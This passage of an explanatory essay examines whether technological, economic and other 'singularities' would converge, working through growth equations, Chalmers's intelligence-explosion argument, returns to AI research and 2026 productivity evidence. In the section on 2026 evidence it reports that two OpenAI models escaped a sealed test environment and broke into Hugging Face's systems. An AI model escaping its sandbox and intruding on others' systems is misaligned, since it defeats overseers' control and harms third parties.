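# Whether singularities in science, the economy, politics and culture would merge into one

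## What a singularity is, and what it would mean for several to become one

The technological singularity is the idea that technical progress could become self-reinforcing and, past some point, impossible for humans to predict or control. In most versions the cause is artificial intelligence (AI). Machines good enough at research would design better machines, which would design better ones still. Some writers have extended the word to the economy, the environment, human evolution and culture, each of which might have its own breaking point. A proposed runaway process or breaking point in one such area is a domain singularity. Whether several of them would amount to one event depends first on what is supposed to break, which the word "singularity" doesn't specify.

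### Three senses of the word

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of "singularity" in use. Four refer to a cause: accelerating change, self-improving technology, an "intelligence explosion" in which machines improve machines, and the arrival of superhuman intelligence. The other five refer to a kind of break and can be reduced to three senses.

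The literal sense of "singularity" comes from mathematics. A model has a finite-time singularity if a quantity in it becomes infinite at a definite date, called the critical time. Sandberg listed the belief that real progress will become infinite in this way as "infinite progress" and remarked that few people, if any, find it plausible.

In a looser sense, a singularity is a point past which prediction fails. Whether prediction fails depends on the forecaster as much as on the world, and it can fail without any quantity becoming infinite.

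A singularity can also be a regime change, after which the old rule of growth no longer describes the system. Sandberg lists three versions: a transition to a new form of organisation, a crisis caused by growing complexity, and the mild case of an inflexion point, where accelerating growth starts to slow.

A horizon and a regime change can occur separately. Weather forecasts fail beyond a couple of weeks although the physics of the atmosphere stays the same. Water turning to ice is a regime change that anyone with a thermometer can predict. A singularity in the literal sense is more closely connected to a regime change. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) describes singularities as idealisations, absent from nature, that "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". Its example is world population, which for most of recorded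 history grew at an ever higher percentage rate. Population on a finite Earth cannot follow such a curve to infinity, so the pattern had to change. The growth rate peaked at about 2.1% a year around 1970 and then fell, decades before the fitted curve would have reached infinity.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Popular accounts often use "exponential" as if it meant "heading for a singularity". It does not. Take a quantity x that starts at 1 and grows in proportion to its own size:

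dx/dt = x

The solution is x = e^t, which doubles every 0.69 units of time. The quantity passes 22,000 by t = 10 and has 44 digits by t = 100, but it is finite at every date. Reaching infinity would take forever, because it would require infinitely many doublings of equal length.

Now let the growth depend on the square of x, again starting from 1:

dx/dt = x²

The percentage growth rate is now x itself, so it rises as the quantity rises. The solution is x = 1/(1 − t), which reaches 2 at t = 0.5, 4 at t = 0.75, 10 at t = 0.9 and 1,000 at t = 0.999, and has no finite value at t = 1. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a single unit of time. In this kind of growth, called hyperbolic, the critical time depends on the starting value. If the quantity starts at 2 instead of 1, the same equation reaches its singularity at t = 0.5. There is therefore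 no particular reason to expect two unconnected hyperbolic processes to reach their singularities at the same time.

Exponents other than 2 can also produce a singularity. Sandberg discusses the general form dx/dt = gx^φ, where g is a constant. Growth is exponential if φ equals 1 and slower than exponential if φ is below 1. Any φ above 1 gives a finite-time singularity. Such a φ implies increasing returns, which means that doubling x more than doubles the speed at which x grows. The date still depends strongly on how far φ exceeds 1. With g and the starting value of x both at 1, the critical time is 1/(φ − 1), so it is t = 10 for φ = 1.1 and t = 100 for φ = 1.01.

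In CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten pointed out that a literal singularity in machine intelligence would need doubling times that shrink to zero. He knew of no theoretical basis for expecting that, and thought almost nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments that human population had done so over the long run, as its annual growth rate rose from 0.001% to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%.

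A quantity's doubling times can keep shrinking without producing a singularity. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives the example dx/dt = x log x. If x starts at 2, successive doublings take 0.69, 0.41 and 0.29 units of time, and later ones shrink towards zero. But they shrink so slowly that the total time has no upper limit, and x is finite at every date. Ord's general test is to add up the time that each small gain takes, from the starting value to infinity. The model has a singularity only if that sum is finite. Johansen and Sornette also show an equation in which the quantity itself stays finite at the critical time and only its growth rate becomes infinite.

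Some growth theorists reject every model with φ above 1 because such models predict infinite knowledge in finite time, which is impossible. Sandberg thought this too hasty, since a model can describe growth well for a long time and then stop applying. He seems right. Exponential growth cannot continue forever in a finite world either, but people still use exponential models. The Forethought paper adds that a hyperbola might fit only a short span of time and still cover many orders of magnitude of growth, if the ceiling is high enough. Such a model gives a latest date by which some neglected factor must take over, but it doesn't show what that factor is or what happens afterwards.

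### Von Neumann, Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The word entered this discussion through Ulam's (1958) obituary, *John von Neumann*. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs in their familiar form could not continue. The sentence is Ulam's paraphrase, although Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* prints a version of it as von Neumann's own words. Ulam gives neither an equation nor a date. On its face, the remark describes a regime change. The blog post *singularity as phase transition* (2011) reads it as a cryptic call to explore a mathematical singularity. "Essential singularity" is a technical term in complex analysis, and von Neumann certainly knew it, but two words in a paraphrase are weak evidence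 that he meant it in that sense.

The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism for a singularity in 1965, when he argued that a machine able to out-think any human could design better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". The passage that later writers quote describes a regime change in which human intelligence is left far behind. Nothing in it becomes infinite, and it does not contain the word "singularity".

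Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made the word a name for the coming transition. In a 1983 magazine essay, which Transpolitica quotes, he used it in the horizon sense, comparing the transition to the centre of a black hole and complaining that it made realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) kept this sense and added a regime change, describing a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity, whereas von Neumann seemed to him to have had ordinary progress in mind. He called the runaway "exponential", which, taken literally, rules out a literal singularity.

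The inventor Ray Kurzweil did most to popularise the idea with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, a reply to the writer Kevin Kelly, Kurzweil (2006) agreed that exponential growth is smooth and looks the same everywhere along the curve. His metaphor was the event horizon around a black hole, which is hard to see past, rather than a point where growth becomes infinite. He sees the break in the consequences of growth. When the early Arpanet grew from 10,000 to 80,000 nodes, only a few thousand scientists cared, but the same three doublings from 10 million nodes changed the world. In Kurzweil's wider theory, as Sandberg reports it, the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially, but even that curve stays finite at every date.

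None of the four used the word literally. The literal sense belongs mainly to people who build growth models, and much confusion comes from assuming that Vinge or Kurzweil meant what those models' equations describe. Eden (2016) reviewed the dispute in *The Singularity Controversy*, written for the think tank Sapience Project. He acknowledged that disagreements over cause, timescale and outcome had raised doubts about whether the term is coherent, but concluded that careful accounts of a technological singularity all involve acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence.

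### Proposals for more than one singularity

By that standard, an economic or ecological singularity would not count unless a superintelligence came with it. The writers who propose such singularities require a discontinuity but not a superintelligence.

In *Two Singularities*, Chace (2015) adds an economic singularity to the technological one. He expects the economic one to come well before the technological one, as automation leaves most people unemployable. He calls it a singularity because he finds it hard to see what would replace the present economic system, or how to get there without turmoil, so his use of the word combines a horizon with a regime change.

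The engineer Marco Alpini goes further. Alpini (2015), in *Does Evolution lead to Singularity?*, defines a singularity as a point where control is lost because processes break down under an excessive rate of change, and he counts five on the way:

- The technological singularity is the familiar one, with self-improving AI as its cause.
- In the evolutionary singularity, people redesign their own bodies and minds, and the improved people build better tools for doing so.
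- The ecological singularity is a collapse of ecosystems under population growth, deforestation and greenhouse gases.
- The carbon singularity is the end of cheap oil, on which transport and food production depend.
- In the economic singularity, an economic model built on endless growth meets resource limits, nearly free digital goods and technological unemployment.

Alpini says that all five influence one another, and he compares the danger to a fall downstairs, where the first slip causes the second. The essay supports this with curves and examples but no model. It also starts from the mistaken premise that an exponential trend by its nature soon reaches a collapse point. The equations above show that it has no such point, so any collapse must come from a limit outside the trend, such as the size of an oil field. It is also unclear whether the five would reinforce one another. Alpini expects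 severe fuel shortages to shrink air travel, break up road transport and threaten the food supply. Such a world would presumably build fewer computers, which would delay the technological singularity.

Anthony Judge's *Emerging Memetic Singularity in the Global Knowledge Society* (Laetus in Praesens, 2009) is more a catalogue than a theory. It lists ten kinds of singularity, including technological, cognitive, communication, subjective and spiritual ones, and then many "end of" scenarios, such as the end of history, of science and of culture. Judge uses the word for nearly any threshold of comprehension or organisation. His most precise entry is the cognitive singularity, the point at which the knowledge a society needs to survive exceeds what any group of people can process. He thinks this could arrive before the technological singularity, whose approach might hasten it. Other entries have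 little in common. In the version he takes from the journalist John Horgan, the "end of science" means that research reaches the limits of knowledge, which is the opposite of runaway progress.

Judge also quotes a 2003 post by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that comes close to discussing a merger. Goertzel separates a "tech" singularity from a "subjective" one, which would be either a drastic change in human experience or the creation of minds that people understand as little as dogs understand people. He wrote that either kind of subjective singularity could in principle happen without the technological one, but he thought the two were likely to happen together, and he reserved the name "The Singularity" for the combination. In the quoted post, he doesn't describe a mechanism that would join them.

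In the blog essay *Could more than one singularity happen at the same time?*, Rick Searle, who describes himself as deeply sceptical of the whole idea, considers several technological singularities reached by different routes. Because countries differ in law and culture, one might pursue superhuman intelligence through genetics while others pursue it through AI or through implants in the brain and body. He suggests that an early lead on one route could reinforce itself and shut out the others, and that a new kind of superior intelligence might refuse to build its own replacement. Transpolitica makes the opposite guess about much the same routes: better computers would help improve brain implants, better implants would help improve computers, and all the routes would speed up together. Neither text includes a measurement that would show which guess is right.

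Chace, Alpini, Judge and Searle are typical of this literature in giving definitions, analogies and lists of trends without specifying how fast one domain would have to act on another for a merger to follow. The term "sub-singularity", which might be used to describe their proposals, has no agreed definition or body of theory.

### Four meanings of "converge"

If there were several domain singularities, they might converge in four different ways.

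The singularities might fall on the same date for unrelated reasons. One domain might drive the rest, for example if runaway AI research caused a break in the economy and then in politics. The domains might together produce a process that none would produce alone. Or they might end up in one order with a single centre of decision, however they got there.

A small example shows the difference between them. Let x be the state of science and y the size of the economy, both starting at 1.

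| | Science, dx/dt | Economy, dy/dt | If the economy is frozen at 1 | If science is frozen at 1 | If the economy starts at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coincidence | x² | y² | Science still infinite at t = 1 | Economy still infinite at t = 1 | Economy infinite at 0.5, science at 1 |
| Science drives | x² | xy | Science still infinite at t = 1 | Economy only exponential | Both infinite at 1 |
| Joint process | xy | xy | Science only exponential | Economy only exponential | Both infinite at 0.69 |

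With both starting values at 1, the three pairs of equations have the same solution, x = y = 1/(1 − t). The curves alone are therefore not enough to tell whether the two domains grow independently, one drives the other, or each drives the other. A shared date in real data would fit all three cases. They give different results only when something holds one domain fixed or changes its starting value, as the last three columns show.

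One singularity can drive another even if they occur at different times. Suppose the economy does not grow until science reaches 10, at t = 0.9, and then begins its own hyperbolic growth from 1. The economic singularity that science caused arrives at t = 1.9, long after the one in science. In practice, the gap could be the time it takes to build factories or pass laws.

The joint process is the most interesting case because looking at each domain separately would miss it. Science alone and the economy alone both grow at a steady percentage. Johansen and Sornette obtain this result in a fuller model with population, capital and technology, where the coupled system explodes although the isolated parts do not. A coupling here is a causal link by which the state of one domain changes the growth of another, in either direction. Alpini uses two of these meanings without choosing between them. He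 describes the singularities as "lining up", which would be coincidence, and also as setting one another off.

None of the equations includes a variable for who makes decisions. Scientific progress and economic output could both enter runaway growth in a world of two hundred rival governments, and a single world government could form by treaty or conquest while growth stayed flat. The closest thing to a theory of the single order is the cybernetician Valentin Turchin's idea of a metasystem transition, in which separate systems come under a higher level of control, as cells did when multicellular organisms evolved. The parts can stay different while depending on the whole, so an economy and a culture could remain distinct within such an order. Sandberg notes that the idea is largely qualitative, and that the transition has no clear definition without a detailed model of the parts. He also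 leaves open whether similar circumstances would lead to similar or different forms of organisation.

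## The technological singularity: arguments for and against

An AI singularity could drive the other domains, or merge with them, only if runaway progress in AI is possible. The argument that it is possible rests on a specific mechanism. Philosophers have examined each of the argument's premises, and economists have begun to measure the quantities it depends on.

### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

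I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion depends on the fact that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. Good concluded that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. "Unquestionably" is too strong, because the argument gives a reason to expect one improvement after another, but an explosion also depends on how large each improvement is and how long it takes.

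The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated the argument as a set of premises, so that critics would have to choose which one to deny. He writes AI for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ for one more intelligent than any human, and AI++ for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The premises are:

1. There will be AI before long.
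2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

He adds "absent defeaters" to each, where a defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop. His deadlines are loose, since "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades.

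Chalmers gives two arguments for premise 1. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to do it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the second argument. Intelligence might evolve on very few planets, and anyone who asks how hard it was for intelligence to evolve must live on one of them. In a later reply to 26 commentaries, which shares the main title *The Singularity*, Chalmers accepted that such doubts leave the evolutionary argument in a secondary role and rested the premise mainly on emulation.

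Premise 2 depends on how people first build AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction isn't extendible. Neither is brain emulation, because copying a brain more accurately doesn't make the copy more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is extendible, because developers can improve the algorithm or train for longer. The most capable AI systems built since 2010 have come from machine learning, so premise 2 looks more plausible now than it did then.

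The argument for an intelligence explosion depends on premise 3, which rests on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He also explains how the thesis could fail. Suppose a 10% gain in intelligence leads to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The total gain would then never exceed about 21%, however many generations followed.

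The AI researcher Drew McDermott thought the argument was unsound because the gains might shrink from one generation to the next. Chalmers answered that the argument assumes a minimum gain for each generation, so shrinking gains would contradict a premise but wouldn't make the logic invalid. He is right about the logic, but the argument then depends on whether a minimum gain is realistic. His main evidence is a comparison between Alan Turing and an average person. He suggests that the difference in their design ability was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important.

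Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, criticizes the comparison on two grounds. It relies on a single moment at the start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. It also treats intelligence as the same thing as design ability, though many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer. Both criticisms seem correct, and one early success can't show that returns would persist through a long chain of machines.

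A related argument concerns speed. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff made it in 1985 and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gave it a compact form in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work. Once machines do the work and run twice as fast, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, put a similar idea into equations. The growth of AI depends on its own level, A, and on the intelligence of whoever does the engineering. Human engineers stay at a constant level, which gives exponential growth. When A reaches the human level, the AI becomes the engineer and the equation turns into

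dA/dt = kA²

If processor performance is the measure of A, with a doubling time of 18 months, and humans start 100 times ahead, AI catches up after ten years and becomes infinite about two years and two months later. Kendiukhov treats these dates as an illustration. The result depends on the exponent being above 1, and processor performance gives no evidence about that.

### How returns to research decide the outcome

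Yudkowsky's version and the exponent of 2 both leave out a familiar fact about research, which is that it tends to get harder. Growth models usually include this through a number called r, the returns to research. It counts how many times technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If A is the quality of AI software and E is all the research so far, both starting at 1, then

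A = E^r

Doubling A means multiplying E by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. Now let AI do the research, with the amount done per month rising in proportion to A. Research during each doubling then runs twice as fast as during the last, and the length of a doubling changes by the factor

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

At r = 1, the work needed for each doubling and the speed of the work both double each time, so every doubling takes equally long and growth is exponential. When r is above 1, the work grows by less than the speed, so each doubling takes less time than the last. The reverse happens when r is below 1.

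For a numerical example, suppose that the first doubling takes 12 months and that nothing goes to waste when more researchers work in parallel.

| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research per doubling, relative to the last | 2.38 | 2 | 1.74 |
| Time per doubling, relative to the last | 1.19 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Time for 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 295 months | 120 months | 70 months |
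| Time for 20 doublings (about 1,000,000-fold) | 1,966 months | 240 months | 87 months |
| Time for infinitely many doublings | No limit | No limit | 93 months |

The 93 months are the sum of a geometric series, 12/(1 − 0.8706). In the previous section's notation, the model makes dA/dt proportional to A^φ, where φ = 2 − 1/r, so φ exceeds 1 exactly when r does. Kendiukhov's basic model has an exponent of 2, which would require an infinite r, so it in effect assumes that research never gets harder.

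If r is just above the threshold, at 1.05, the singularity comes after about 31 years, and most of that time would look like ordinary exponential growth. If r is below the threshold, at 0.8, progress slows with every doubling, but AI software still becomes 1,000 times better in under 25 years. If that much better software amounted to AI++, premise 3 would be true on Chalmers's loose deadline without any runaway. Eden reports that the physicist Eric Chaisson holds a roughly similar view. He accepts acceleration and superintelligence but not a discontinuity, because on a cosmic scale he sees no reason to rank this step above earlier leaps in complexity.

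The acceleration also depends on how well AI researchers can work in parallel. Twice as many might duplicate one another's experiments or wait for the same results. If doubling their number made research only 1.6 times as fast, each doubling at r = 1.25 would take 1.74/1.6, or about 1.09, times as long as the last, so progress would no longer accelerate. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* includes this loss as a separate parameter in its model, along with r, the initial speed-up from automating research and the distance to the limits of software.

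### Estimates of r

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by the economist Tom Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, derives a way to measure the return to research from two growth rates. When progress is steady, the return equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computing power ("compute") needed to train a model to a given level. The inputs are researchers, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. The ratio already includes any loss from parallel work, so its threshold is 1.

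Their calibration assumes that efficiency and inputs both triple each year, which gives a return of ln 3/ln 3 = 1, exactly at the threshold. But the published estimates of efficiency growth they collect vary widely. With inputs still tripling, the same formula gives the following returns for each estimate.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly growth in efficiency | Implied return |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training (pretraining), small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
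| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, the estimate used in the calibration | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All stages of development | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All stages of development, a 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

The inputs are also uncertain. Estimates of staff growth at the leading companies range from twofold to threefold a year, and if all inputs had only doubled each year, the tripling of efficiency would imply a return of 1.6. Growth of research inputs has probably sped up since these estimates. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster input growth lowers the return unless efficiency growth has sped up too. The published numbers vary too much for anyone to tell whether the true return is above or below 1.

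In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) conclude that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns even without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite the same paper for the finding that AI software progress does not accelerate by itself. The two statements are compatible because better software does little to make the next discovery easier for a fixed number of researchers, but could still cause acceleration by adding automated researchers.

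### Diminishing returns and S-curves

Thorstad's case against a singularity centres on diminishing returns. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first. The remaining problems are harder whoever works on them, so replacing human researchers with machines would not remove the difficulty. His main example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, the research productivity behind it fell 18-fold, and the doublings continued only because labour and capital increased enormously.

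The example supports his argument less than it seems to. A doubling every two years over 43 years comes to about 21 doublings. If the pace held steady while research productivity fell 18-fold, research effort must have risen about 18-fold, which is a little over four doublings. That implies a return of about five doublings for each doubling of effort, far above the threshold. Chips are not AI software, and much of the effort went into things that AI researchers could not supply by thinking faster. But the calculation shows that steeply falling research productivity is compatible with a runaway, which depends on whether each improvement adds more research capacity than the next one needs.

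His remark about Turing contains a better objection, which also applies to r. An r measured over the past few years describes only one stretch of the curve, but a runaway needs r to stay above 1 over many doublings. He cites Theodore Modis on the danger of extrapolating accelerating growth when it is likely to flatten out. On the standard flattening curve, the logistic or S-curve, the percentage growth rate falls linearly as the quantity approaches its ceiling. At a tenth of the ceiling, the rate is still 90% of its original value, so the trend gives little warning of the slowdown.

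Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models how a ceiling would end a runaway. His threshold resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic:

R = χa/σ

R equals χa/σ, where a is how much a gain in AI capability raises later research productivity, χ is the share of that effect that survives testing and integration into a successor, and σ is the rate at which research gets harder. Gains grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1. In the reference case, capability x runs from 0 today to a ceiling at 1, and σ equals 2/(1 − x). If χa stays at 5, R is 2.5 at the start, 1.25 halfway to the ceiling and 0.5 at x = 0.8. Gains therefore grow until x reaches 0.6, then shrink without outside intervention.

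The best reply to Modis is that a ceiling limits how far runaway growth can go but doesn't prevent it. Burtsev's ceiling applies to one research paradigm, and a new architecture could raise it. Chalmers thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits of information processing. If he is right, progress that follows an S-curve could far exceed human ability before leveling off. There would then be no singularity in the literal sense, but there could still be a regime change.

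### Compute, experiments and training time

Research on AI needs more than researchers, and one slow component can limit the whole process. Thorstad illustrates this with an example from economists. If nine-tenths of a computation can speed up without limit but the last tenth can't speed up at all, the whole becomes at most ten times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues reach a similar result for the different algorithms that go into an AI model. If two necessary processes start out using equal amounts of compute, reducing one's use to zero only halves the total. They therefore expect AI-assisted research to produce growth spurts that stall unless AI also begins to improve the slow component.

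Experiments are the most likely bottleneck. By one estimate, OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and only 10% on the final training of models it released. A million AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would soon have more ideas than they could test. Training a model from scratch also takes months, but Eth and Davidson conclude that there are possible ways around both bottlenecks. One reason, according to the summary posted with *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, is that better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient, so runaway software progress could shorten both delays.

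That reply works as long as companies use the saving for speed. They could also use it to run larger experiments, which they might need if the benefits of new algorithms appear only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues review an inconclusive attempt to estimate how well extra labour can replace experimental compute.

In the worked example with r = 1.25, the eleventh doubling takes three months and the eighteenth a little over one. If a new AI model always needed three months of training before it could help with research, the later doublings could not follow this schedule. Any fixed minimum delay rules out a literal singularity in this growth model, because research at each moment would depend on AI that was finished at least that long ago, and that AI is finite. Growth could still be faster than exponential. Burtsev similarly finds that one development cycle cannot multiply the effect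 of a small gain by more than R, however much research goes on.

Evidence also suggests that the benefit of better algorithms depends on how much compute is available. The usual model sets capability equal to A × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute, so better algorithms raise capability by the same proportion at every scale. But much past progress came from algorithms that help most in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version, in which capability equals T times the smaller of A and T. With T stuck at 100, improving A from 100 to 1,000 raises capability tenfold in the usual model and not at all in the extreme one. They add that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because compute kept growing, and might find other kinds if it stopped, which would weaken the objection. Past data can't test that, since compute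 has never stopped growing.

### No single scale of intelligence

Other critics doubt that "more intelligent" has a definite enough meaning for the idea of an intelligence explosion to make sense. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it measures. Chalmers replied that such a measure would still capture something people care about, so an explosive increase in it would matter.

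Chalmers's 2010 paper gives a more complete answer, with an argument that doesn't depend on intelligence. It requires only a capacity G, such as programming ability, that meets two conditions. A system with more G must be proportionately better at creating systems with G, and people must be able to build a system with more G than they have. Any other capacity H will explode along with G only if the two are correlated, which Chalmers says is a substantive question for each H. He finds the correlation more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

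This seems to answer the objection to a single scale, but it also means that an explosion in G might leave most of life unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this in their equations by separating narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. In their model, whether algorithmic progress can sustain its own acceleration depends only on the narrow capabilities. They think runaway progress on tasks with easily checked answers, such as software, games and mathematics, is more likely in the near term than broad runaway progress. Skills gained on those tasks could spill over to others, for instance if a system built to win benchmarks discovered how to learn from far fewer examples.

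Thorstad points out that the number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in compute brought roughly linear gains in performance. How strongly these results count against an intelligence explosion depends partly on the units. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds. Chalmers had conceded that whether his own argument succeeds can depend on the scale used.

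The growth models avoid this problem by representing the whole feedback loop, including how much a given improvement in software raises research output. The scale used to measure capability then cancels out. Thorstad's data do not show how large that effect on research output is.

### The evidence in 2026

On 25 July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Days earlier, his company had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter disputed Altman's claim in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They pointed out that a model's parameters don't change after training, so the models that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from it. Making a model smarter takes a new training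 run, which people start. They also denied that human and machine intelligence can be placed on a single scale, since AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do.

Riemer and Peter's point about fixed parameters is true but doesn't settle the matter. Good's machine designs a successor and need not change itself. Burtsev accordingly treats the whole research system, including the people in it, as what improves. A model with frozen parameters can write the code and generate the training data for the next model, and Riemer and Peter acknowledge that models already do such work. Whether this leads to runaway improvement depends on how much faster the next model arrives as a result.

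There is plenty of evidence that AI now helps, mostly from the companies themselves. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also reported that Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions about AI research than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, though, and survey estimates of the productivity gain vary widely. Technical workers surveyed by METR, which evaluates AI models, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic's staff reported about 4 times. Cunningham and colleagues, who collect these figures, think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. An influential METR study in 2025 found that AI made experienced programmers slower.

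Direct measures of capability also have limits. METR's time horizon is the time a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (2026) called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models have reached that range. Better tasks would extend the measure's range but wouldn't identify a runaway. Burtsev shows that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient for one. Money and staff can produce fast progress while R is below 1, and a loop with R just above 1 can at first amplify too slowly for anyone to notice.

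Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the loop itself. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if human labour, chips and other outside inputs stopped growing, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. It requires

return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to software > 1

They put the return at 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and estimate its response to software at 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The condition then holds if one extra point raises research productivity by at least 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

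The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI helped engineers. If productivity has risen fourfold since then, each point has added about 9% (1.09^16 is about 4). Meeting the 15% threshold would have required roughly a tenfold gain. At 9% per point, doubling the efficiency of AI software raises research productivity by a little under half, but with a return of 1, the next doubling takes twice as much research. Each doubling would therefore take about 1.4 times as long as the last if outside inputs stopped growing.

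This is the best available test of whether AI has entered a runaway, and it counts against Altman, but the result is fragile. The 2026 estimate of tenfold yearly growth in efficiency would give a return of 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%. Anthropic's fourfold gain would then exceed the threshold, but METR's survey figures, which work out at 2% to 4% a point, would not. The fourfold figure is also for Mythos Preview, whereas the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. People's reports about their own tasks probably overstate the effect on research as a whole, because labour is only one of its inputs.

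An average since February 2025 may also hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues think that each point is worth more than it used to be, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The forecasts they cite vary a good deal and cover different events. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute, which combines chips and algorithms, would triple its pace by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. That could happen without the acceleration the METR panel considered, because an AI that can build its successor unaided might still take longer over each generation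 than the last.

Better data from one company might still give the wrong answer about the industry. Burtsev extends his model to several laboratories that learn from one another. Suppose a gain of 1 at either of two laboratories produces a further gain of 0.6 there and 0.5 at the other in the next cycle. In isolation, both are below the threshold for runaway growth, and a gain of 1 shrinks to 0.6 and then 0.36. When they share their improvements, a gain of 1 at both grows to 1.1 and then 1.21 at each. A company that measured only its internal loop would conclude that its gains were shrinking, even while the two laboratories together were in runaway growth.

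## Science: whether discovery could run away

Scientific knowledge can help produce more scientific knowledge. An understanding of lenses led to the telescope, which astronomers used to discover moons. Useful discoveries also attract money, which pays for more researchers. If each round of discovery sped up the next enough, science could have its own singularity, with or without AI.

This feedback loop is weaker than the one in AI research. A better AI model does better research, and a company can copy it in minutes. Most scientific discoveries, such as identifying a new beetle, don't improve anyone's ability to make more. When a discovery leads to a better instrument, someone still has to build it and wait for the data. A cancer trial has to run until patients have recovered or relapsed, and other researchers then have to check the result before they can safely build on it.

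### Donoho's reproducibility singularity

The statistician David Donoho thinks some fields are already crossing a singularity, because their researchers hardly have to wait for one another any more. *Data Science at the Singularity* (Donoho, 2023) attributes the rapid progress of machine learning to three practices. Researchers share their data, share code that others can run immediately, and compete in open challenges, where everyone attempts the same task on the same data and a public leaderboard ranks the scores.

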